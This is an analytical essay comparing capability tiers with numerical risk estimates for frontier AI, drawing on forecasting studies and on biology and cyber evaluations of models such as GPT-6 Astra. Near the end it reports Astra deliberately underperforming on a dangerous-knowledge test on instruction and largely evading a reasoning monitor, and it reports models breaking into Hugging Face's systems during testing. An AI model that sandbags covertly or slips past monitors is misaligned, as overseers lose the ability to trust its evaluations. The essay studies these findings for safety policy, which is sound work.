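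Better lists of phrases for expressing uncertainty can reduce this kind of misreading. Ho, Budescu and colleagues built such lists from evidence about what people take the words to mean in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017). Readers understood these lists better than those used by the UN's climate panel and by US and British intelligence. The same method could help AI companies that rate risk in words, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports.

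### How finely can people judge?

For each question, Friedman and colleagues also found the smallest number of bins at which the median loss in accuracy was no longer statistically detectable. The average was 6.1, and 42% of questions needed more than seven. When they applied the same test to individuals, the average superforecaster needed 11.3 bins.

These figures don't count the distinctions that people can make, because a small loss from rounding is easier to detect in someone who has made more forecasts. Forecasters who answered more questions did have higher figures, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of easier detection from the benefits of practice. Training and teamwork, which the project assigned at random, were each associated with about half a bin more. Numeracy and education made no detectable difference once the researchers adjusted for overall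 accuracy.

Left to themselves, people use more values than seven. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that tournament participants used an average of 22 to 30 different probabilities in a year. That alone doesn't show that the extra values carry information, but rounding superforecasters' predictions to the nearest 10 percentage points did make them significantly less accurate. (The chapter also gives the superforecasters' average loss with seven equal bins as 10.4%, where the article has 40.4%. This is probably a misprint, since the other figures in its table match the article's.)

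*Precision of Sets of Forecasts* (niplav, 2023) rejects rounding as a test because rounding can happen to move a forecast towards the right answer, and because very coarse rounding improves the scores of forecasters who do worse than chance. The first problem mostly averages out in large datasets like the Good Judgment Project's. The second could hide some of the accuracy that good forecasters lose when a group also contains bad ones.

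As an alternative, niplav proposes adding random noise to the forecasts and seeing how much it takes before the scores get noticeably worse. The noise is added to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't. On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 33% to 50%. The noise could be about 1.5 units wide before scores got noticeably worse for forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's surveys, and about 1.2 for those from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. On the usual definition of log-odds, a width of 1.5 would move a 50% forecast to between about 32% and 68%, and a 2% forecast to between about 1% and 4%.

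Those widths depend on niplav's arbitrary cutoff for "noticeably worse", so they don't show the limit of what forecasters know. The choice of scale is more useful for designing tiers, because it implies that bins should be narrow near 0% and 100% and wide in the middle. The official intelligence scale has narrow bins at both ends, which helps to explain why superforecasters' average loss from rounding was 6.1% on that scale and 40.4% with seven equal bins.

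### What people do with numbers and words

Rounding tests start with a number someone has already given, so they can't show whether that person would have judged better or worse if asked for a word instead, or how the recipient would use the answer. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments on both questions with 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and 3,017 members of the public.

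In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed operation, such as a raid to free hostages. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the building, and others that there was a 65% chance. Members of the public who saw numbers supported the operations less, by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, contrary to the common worry that numbers create an illusion of rigour and so encourage reckless action. In one group of 199 officials, numbers lowered support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. In the other group of officials, the average effect across all the scenarios was close to zero. The experiment had no right answers, so it can't show whether the extra caution was wise.

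In the second experiment, officials estimated probabilities themselves. Those who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose among seven phrases. Other ways of translating the phrases into numbers shrank the gap to between 6% and 11%. The gap arose because people who answered in percentages were overconfident and gave more extreme answers. Most of the gap came from the weakest judges. People with better-than-median scores did about equally well with percentages and phrases.

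Expressing forecasts in words does not prevent overconfidence, though. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time, and those they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. Two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to everything, and 96% would have scored better by being less certain throughout.

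Coarse bins can improve the forecasts of people who are this overconfident. If officials say 90% and are right 57% of the time, those statements have an average Brier score of about 0.35. Rounding the 90% to 75%, as two bins would, improves the score to 0.28. The case for precise estimates therefore depends on who is estimating and whether anyone has checked their record.

Some of the problem is easy to fix. In the same research, officials who spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't. The officials were giving quick answers to survey questions, mostly about current facts, and may do better when they have time to analyse a real decision.

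The wording of a question also affects the probabilities people give. When different officials judged opposite versions of the same statement, the average probabilities added up to 110% instead of 100%. An AI company might therefore get a higher figure if it asks its experts for the chance that a model has crossed a threshold than if it asks for the chance that it has not and subtracts the answer from 100%.

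### From forecasts to capability tiers

The 11.8% or 31.4% loss can't serve as an estimate of what a company's tiers discard, because a capability tier is not a probability and has no midpoint to compare with an outcome. The general pattern is more likely to apply to tiers. Forecasters lost more accuracy when there were fewer categories, when they were more skilled, and when their estimates differed in ways the categories didn't capture.

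The tournament's questions were also well suited to precise forecasts. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and the outcome was then clear. Precision helped across the time horizons in the data, but no question ran for many years. "Will this model contribute to a catastrophic attack?" might never have a clear answer, because investigators may be unable to establish what the attackers learned from the model. Whether a model will pass a particular test within three months is much closer to what the tournament asked, and forecasters' record on AI is more direct evidence about such questions.

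The Good Judgment Project asked everyone for numbers, so Friedman and colleagues also could not compare people who gave percentages with people who chose categories from the start. They argue that an analyst has to place a judgement on the number line anyway before picking the right phrase. That may be true of "likely", which has an official range, but OpenAI's advisory group can decide whether a model meets a written description without estimating a probability. Giving percentages would be a new task for its members, and the experiments with officials suggest that some would do it badly without training and feedback.

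If the pattern carries over, it is most worrying for schemes with two or three categories, which the AI companies use. For forecasters as a whole, going from two bins to seven equal ones cut the average loss of accuracy from 31.4% to 1.9%, and using the official boundaries cut it to 0.7%. For most people, a few well-placed categories were nearly as accurate as exact percentages, although superforecasters still lost some accuracy.

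But a mistake that barely changes the Brier score can still be expensive. In the earlier example, the company should buy safeguard A at a risk of 0.1% and switch to B at 0.875%. The study extended the official "remote" bin down to 0%, so it covers everything up to 5%, including both cutoffs. Mistaking a risk of 0.2% for one of 1.8% adds less than 0.0003 to the expected Brier score but costs that company $270 million a year. Categories for catastrophic risks would have to separate probabilities far below 5%, perhaps by factors of ten.

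It is much less clear that anyone can judge risks that finely. Out of 500 independent events, about one should happen if each has a 0.2% chance, and about nine if each has a 1.8% chance. To find out who can tell these two probabilities apart, researchers would need hundreds of resolved questions with probabilities this low, but the 2018 study had only 380 questions across all probabilities.

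## Can frontier AI risk be estimated more finely than the tiers?

The main defence of capability tiers is that people may be unable to judge very small risks finely. If so, a figure such as "0.6%" would be falsely precise, and reporting a tier would be more honest.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defends tiers on roughly these grounds, although it argues that risk thresholds are better in principle. Other industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A limit of this kind puts cyberattacks and biological attacks on the same scale, so a company can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. The limit also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Koessler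 and colleagues observed that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that was.

Their main objection is that the estimates are too unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about terrorists and weak points in society's defences. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easier. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each step of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the overall risk estimate.

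They recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, then use these to help set capability thresholds by working out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit without safeguards. Companies should rely primarily on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk estimates would inform but not determine these decisions, and would count for more as they became more reliable.

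The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly describes risk thresholds as the most direct link to effects on society but hard to implement, and capability thresholds as "an effective compromise". The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers often come from experts rather than historical data. The Forum has an interest in the question, because its members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which would be subject to any numerical limit. But Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, reached much the same conclusion.

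SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, replies in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that companies make these estimates anyway. Its staff say they have often had a conversation in which one person calls a model too dangerous even with the planned safeguards, because a certain kind of attack could kill over a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5%, and they end up arguing about whether 5% is acceptable. A capability threshold depends on the same two judgements but leaves them unstated, so outsiders can't criticise them. SaferAI also points to nuclear power, where early risk estimates were poor but improved because experts had to publish their methods and face criticism.

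The reply is only partly convincing, because the view about risk implied by choosing a safeguard may be very coarse. If the company in the earlier example buys safeguard A and not B, it acts as though the risk is between 0.1% and 0.875%, but it need not have a finer estimate. Finding out whether experts can estimate risk more finely than the tiers do requires asking them for numbers and checking whatever can be checked.

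### Estimates of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again assuming that AI models had reached various levels of ability. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% under the assumption that AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

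The participants also considered safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass restrictions and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Both cases would fall in the same capability tier because the model's ability is the same, even though the estimated risk differs by a factor of about three.

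*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk only from individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus. It combines six quantities: how many people have the relevant training, what share could make the virus, what share would be caught or stopped, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack would be to start an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti drew the values from past cases, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and a survey, and calculated 90% ranges by simulation. In the AI scenario, models enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and help attackers plan. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

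In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before and after they learned the results of a laboratory trial. The table compares the three studies. Its AI scenario for Parry and colleagues is a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of novices with AI models complete the laboratory tasks, compared with 5% of novices without them.

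| Source of estimate | Event | Baseline annual risk | Risk in the AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | The same | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |

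The medians are close, but they are for different events. The studies are also not fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped Righetti run a survey and carried out the study by Parry and colleagues. The individual forecasts behind the medians varied widely. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the baseline risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

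Nobody can yet check these probabilities, but two related predictions have been tested. Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched that team by April 2025.

In the laboratory trial, by contrast, forecasters expected more success than participants achieved. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who could use AI models from summer 2025, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%, and superforecasters were closest, with 16% and 8%. Only a handful of people in each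 group completed all three tasks, so the trial could have missed a modest effect, and models have improved a great deal since.

The forecasters had therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a similar gap. On computer-based biology problems, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A company that converts test scores into risk estimates has to guess how much of such a gain carries over to practical work, and any capability threshold based on those scores depends on the same guess.

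Sixty-five forecasters answered again after seeing the trial results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasters disagreed less. The estimates moved in a sensible direction given the evidence, but the forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts, so some may just have moved towards the group.

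### Estimates of cyber risk

SaferAI tried to connect test scores to harm more directly. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), used five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The fastest human teams took between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. Experts considered a criminal group that had already gained access to a large company. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of creating working malware if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. They were told to assume a 25% chance without AI. Their estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers had to discard two people's answers because they had misread the question.

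*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended this to nine kinds of attack. The researchers calculated expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, required 50 estimates from each of nine experts. For the other scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts.

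Estimated damage rose with the best AI then available in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline figures.

In the ransomware scenario, the uncertainty lies more in quantities, such as the number of attackers, than in probabilities. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%, while their probability estimates were within 6% on average. Errors like these multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low. In the study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

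Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements. Two people who disagree about whether a model is High may not know whether they disagree about the model, the attackers or the targets, but they can tell once the four factors are written out.

The cost of such estimates is also falling. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters did slightly better than a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the difference was far from statistically significant. A company could therefore ask AI forecasters for thousands of estimates and repeat them for every model. But most of the risk questions above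 are conditional, such as how likely an epidemic would be if AI had a certain ability, and Alexander lists conditional questions as a remaining challenge for AI forecasters.

### The record of AI forecasts

Fine estimates deserve more trust if the people making them have been right about AI before. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

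Some of the misses were large. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

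Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in another survey was 40% on FrontierMath for 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's median forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low, which is more worrying for anyone using that test to estimate cyber risk.

This record weakens the case for trusting fine estimates. Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy the most in the 2018 study of world politics, but their skill evidently did not carry over to predicting the pace of AI. Averaging more forecasts would not have removed the errors either, because most were in the same direction.

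But sorting the forecasts into tiers would not have removed the bias. Someone who expects a model to cross a threshold in 2030 will prepare too late if it crosses in 2026, whether they recorded the forecast as a date or a tier. Having numbers at least made the error easy to measure. Todd traced some of it to misreading growth curves, on which a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting for this.

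The record also doesn't show that forecasters underestimate *harm*. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, and the laboratory trial found less practical help than people had predicted.

### Noisy estimates and useless ones

An estimate is useless if people would be equally likely to give it whether the true risk was high or low. The estimates above are noisy, meaning they can be far from the truth, but noise alone doesn't make them useless. Whether rounding them to tiers loses much information depends on how large the noise is compared with the width of the tiers.

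Suppose each tier has width w, and a reader who sees only the tier assumes that the risk is at its midpoint. Rounding to the midpoint moves each estimate by up to w/2 in either direction. If estimates are spread evenly across the tiers, the average squared movement is w²/12, which adds to the estimate's existing error variance. If the existing error has a standard deviation of half a tier, its variance is w²/4, and rounding adds a third to it. If the standard deviation is a whole tier, rounding adds only a twelfth.

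The table extends the calculation. Its last column gives the chance that separate estimates rank two models correctly when one's true risk is half a tier higher than the other's, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed. When both models are in the same tier, the label alone gives at best a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Error variance added by rounding | Chance of ranking the two models correctly |
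|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a tier | 133% | 92% |
| Half a tier | 33% | 76% |
| One tier | 8% | 64% |
| Two tiers | 2% | 57% |

The false-precision argument is therefore strong when the noise is at least as wide as a tier. Suppose each tier covered a factor of ten in probability, such as 0.1% to 1%. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 tiers if the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. Rounding estimates to the nearest tier would then add 24% to the error variance. If each tier covered a factor of 100, rounding would nearly double it.

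The disagreement in the survey by Parry and colleagues is less favourable to finer estimates. The gap between the bottom and top quarters of forecasters implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 tiers, again with each tier covering a factor of ten. Rounding the answer of a single randomly chosen forecaster to the nearest tier would lose almost nothing, adding about 3% to the error variance. The median of many forecasters should be less noisy, but only to the extent that they don't share the same errors.

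These results suggest that experts may be able to distinguish biological risks that differ by a factor of ten, but probably not a risk of 0.85% from one of 0.90%. That would justify using more than two or three categories if the risks of different models span several factors of ten, but it would not justify reporting risks to decimal places.

Rounding to a company's top tier can be worse than the formula implies, because that tier has no upper limit. A model keeps the same label however far it moves past the threshold.

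Comparisons between models can be more reliable than the individual estimates. If Righetti's figure for the number of willing attackers is three times too high, it inflates the estimates for two successive models by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. A company that uses the same method each time could therefore notice risk doubling within a tier even if it doesn't know the true level.

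### What a range adds

A company can avoid false precision by publishing a range with its estimate. An estimate of "1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%" doesn't imply that the experts can tell 1.0% from 1.1%, but it contains much more information than "High".

The width of the range can change the decision. Two models could each have a median estimate of 1%, one with a range of 0.9% to 1.1% and the other with Righetti's range. A company choosing between safeguards A and B in the earlier example should use the average probability, not the median. For the first model, the average is about 1%, and B saves $50 million a year compared with A. For the second, the small chance of a very high risk raises the average to about 2.5%, if the uncertainty has the same bell shape as before. B then saves $650 million a year, so the case for it is much stronger, even though the two models would share a tier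 and a median estimate.

A range also helps a company decide what to investigate. Righetti's range lies entirely above 0.1%, so further research is unlikely to show that safeguard A is a waste of money. The range extends well below and above 0.875%, so a study that narrowed it could change the choice between A and B. A company that knows only the tier can't tell which of its models are worth testing further.

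But people often give ranges that are too narrow. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked visitors to a website for 90% ranges on questions about AI progress. On one question, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half of them could be right. Murray and colleagues found a related problem among their nine cyber experts, some of whom gave estimates far from everyone else's but with ranges that were hardly any wider. A published range is therefore best treated as a minimum for the real uncertainty, unless the forecasters who gave it have a good record. They can build that record by counting how often the answer falls inside their ranges on questions that resolve quickly, such as next quarter's test scores.

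### Tests that models have maxed out

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It then can't separate strong models from stronger ones, as happened with ExploitBench when GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, so a test can become saturated soon after a company starts to rely on it.

Suppose two models take a test with 40 tasks, the number in Cybench. One model fails one task in a hundred and the other fails one in a thousand. The first will get a perfect score 67% of the time, and the second 96%. A perfect score is only weak evidence of which model took the test. Yet in an attack that has 100 steps of similar difficulty and allows no retries, the first model would succeed 37% of the time and the second 90%.

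This affects both tiers and numerical estimates. SaferAI's cyber risk models use the hardest task an AI can solve as their input, so once an AI can solve the hardest task on the list, further improvement doesn't change the estimate. Similarly, a company assigning a tier can't tell from a perfect score whether a model is just over a threshold, far over it or, if the test was too easy, still under it. A numerical estimate should at least have a higher upper limit after saturation, to show readers that the test no longer limits how high the risk could be. To lower that limit, the company needs harder tests or other evidence, such as trials with real users.

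## What did the tiers show and hide in biology and cybersecurity?

Anthropic and OpenAI each moved a model into a higher biology tier for the first time in 2025. Both acted as a precaution, without having concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, the third safety level in its original policy. All its earlier models had stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that those models crossed the threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. It could not clearly rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model crossed the threshold.

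In one of Anthropic's published tests, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored them. People with only the internet averaged 25%, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Each average had a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but left it at ASL-2.

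For Opus 4, Anthropic turned on filters against a narrow range of dangerous requests and strengthened its protection of the model's weights. An estimate of the probability that the model needed these safeguards would probably not have changed the decision, since Anthropic was willing to adopt them while still unsure. An estimate could have mattered more for Sonnet 4. If the possibility that Opus 4 needed the filters was enough to justify them, outsiders would want to know how much less likely Sonnet 4 was to need them. Anthropic published no probability for either model.

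OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It published test scores, again without a probability, and activated the safeguards that its framework requires for High models. The tier had already been useful before the release. OpenAI later recalled that in June, as its models approached the threshold, it had set out its plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security.

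More than a year later, OpenAI still described such a rating as a precaution. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra High in biology and adds that laboratory studies may eventually change this conclusion. The rating relies on four tests of laboratory knowledge, with indicative thresholds based on experts' performance. Astra refused many questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound by counting refusals as correct answers. The table gives both scores for Astra and the scores of two cheaper models, also rated High, that OpenAI released later in September.

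| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 56–63% | 51% | 49% |
| Correcting published protocols | 54% | 41–45% | 44% | 35% |
| Knowledge usually learned by experience | 80% | 63–90% | 79% | 69% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36% | 48–63% | 45% | 39% |

Astra passed three of the thresholds if refusals count as correct, but two if they count as wrong. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests are saturated or close to it. The system card reports all of this, but not how likely OpenAI thinks it is that Astra could give a novice meaningful help.

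That probability would affect OpenAI's decisions only if the company were willing to relax safeguards for some High models. Luna would be the obvious candidate, since it scored below Sol on all four tests. Relaxing Luna's safeguards would remove some obstacles for ordinary biologists, because the model refused about 4% of harmless biology requests in OpenAI's testing.

### What "cannot rule out" combines

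A company may be unable to rule out a capability because the model probably has it, or because nobody has measured the model well. In another invented example, model X has a 90% chance of being over a threshold and model Y has a 15% chance. Safeguards cost $50 million a year. They cut the expected annual loss from $1 billion to $200 million if a model is over the threshold, and achieve nothing if it is under. They are worth buying for any model with more than a 6.25% chance of being over the threshold, so the company is right to treat both models as over it.

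But the company should not do the same research on both models. Suppose a $10 million study could settle the question at once. For Y, there is an 85% chance that the study would let the company drop the safeguards and save $50 million, so it is worth $42.5 million. For X, the study is worth only $5 million, which is less than it costs, so the company should skip it. A shared "cannot rule out" label leads to the right safeguards here but does not show which model needs more testing.

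If the study took nine months, the company could save at most three months of spending on safeguards that year, so the study's value for Y would fall to about $10.6 million, barely more than its cost.

Anthropic described a real case of this problem in February 2026, when it replaced its numbered safety levels and wrote that biological risk was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and companies have stronger models by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had applied safeguards anyway, but it thought its own uncertainty made a weak case for action by the rest of the industry.

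A graded estimate would have been most useful to other companies and governments. A government can weigh a 30% chance that a model is over a threshold, but it can't tell whether "we cannot rule it out" means 2% or 80%. Even a range as wide as 10% to 60% would have been more informative than the finding.

Tests can also mislead if a model deliberately does badly. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all the deliberate errors made by GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its abilities when instructed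 to, but not whether it tends to do so without instructions.

This is a bigger problem for a finding that a model is *below* a threshold. OpenAI decided that Astra was not Critical in biology because it fell short on all four current tests for that tier. Those tests use stand-ins for dangerous work, such as predicting how changes to a harmless protein affect its function. For three of the four, OpenAI wrote that setting an indicative threshold was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A probability could reflect doubts about the tests and thresholds, which the label "not Critical" leaves out.

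The news site gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement generally bias companies towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. The two decisions in 2025 went against that bias, and a later one suggests that a company may add protections even after such a finding. According to the same site, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed its threshold for non-novel biological and chemical weapons but not its threshold for novel ones, and then introduced protections for both.

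The protections can also be more finely graded than the tiers. When a filter flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Some legitimate researchers lose access to the stronger model for that request but still get an answer from a capable one.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It announced this on 7 August without publishing any scores. It did list the measures it was taking, including isolating test environments, restricting Astra's access to networks and tools, and pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

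These measures delayed work and used substantial computing power. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

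The tier was not the only reason for the slowdown. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing without production safeguards. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not publicly named. In August, OpenAI gave both this incident and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but in September it linked a two-week pause in some frontier training specifically to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that, according to the company, the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. It is therefore unclear from the public record how much of the delay would have happened if Astra had clearly been below Critical.

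The additional monitoring and the strictest security controls are easier to attribute, because OpenAI explicitly tied them to the possibility that Astra was Critical. The company also held back its largest training run, which it restarted on 28 August after setting new safety and security requirements. It designated Astra Critical four days later.

By then, OpenAI had much stronger evidence. In one test, its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools, but no hints about where to look. After 29 hours, Astra had found previously unknown flaws and built a working attack. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to attack the official release too, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

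Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category. Both of OpenAI's conditions for Critical involve hardened systems, and one requires success against many such systems. The two sets of tests used different targets, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they leave some doubt about how far over the threshold Astra was, or whether everyone would agree that it was over.

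A probability estimate would likely not have changed OpenAI's decisions after 7 August. The company had already tightened security because Astra *might* be Critical, so being 95% sure rather than 70% sure on 1 September would have given it little reason to act differently.

An estimate might have been more useful before August. OpenAI had to pause work because its research systems were not secure enough for a model that might be Critical. If staff had estimated every month how likely the next model was to reach that tier, a rise from 5% to 20% could have prompted them to upgrade the systems earlier. OpenAI's announcements do not mention such a forecast. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, so the estimate might have been too low to prompt any action.

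The written tier had an advantage once the results came in, because OpenAI had decided years earlier that the abilities it called Critical would require much stronger safeguards. With only a probability, its leaders would first have had to agree on what level was too high, since the company has no numerical limit. A company could set such a limit in advance, but OpenAI needed a rule in August, and its existing tier led to costly action overnight.

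That action also affected people defending computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some businesses and government agencies from finding and fixing weaknesses. OpenAI responded by giving different users different access. In one test, it asked Astra to build harmless demonstrations that a software flaw can be exploited, which defenders use to decide what to fix first. The same model at the same tier completed 2.4% of these requests with the standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted users in the Daybreak Blue programme.

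### Models that share a tier

An independent test supports OpenAI's distinction between GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

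Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The results don't show how often it would succeed against a defended company, because the simulation had no security team responding to the attack and a setup error gave the model a head start. But the difference between models on opposite sides of the threshold was large.

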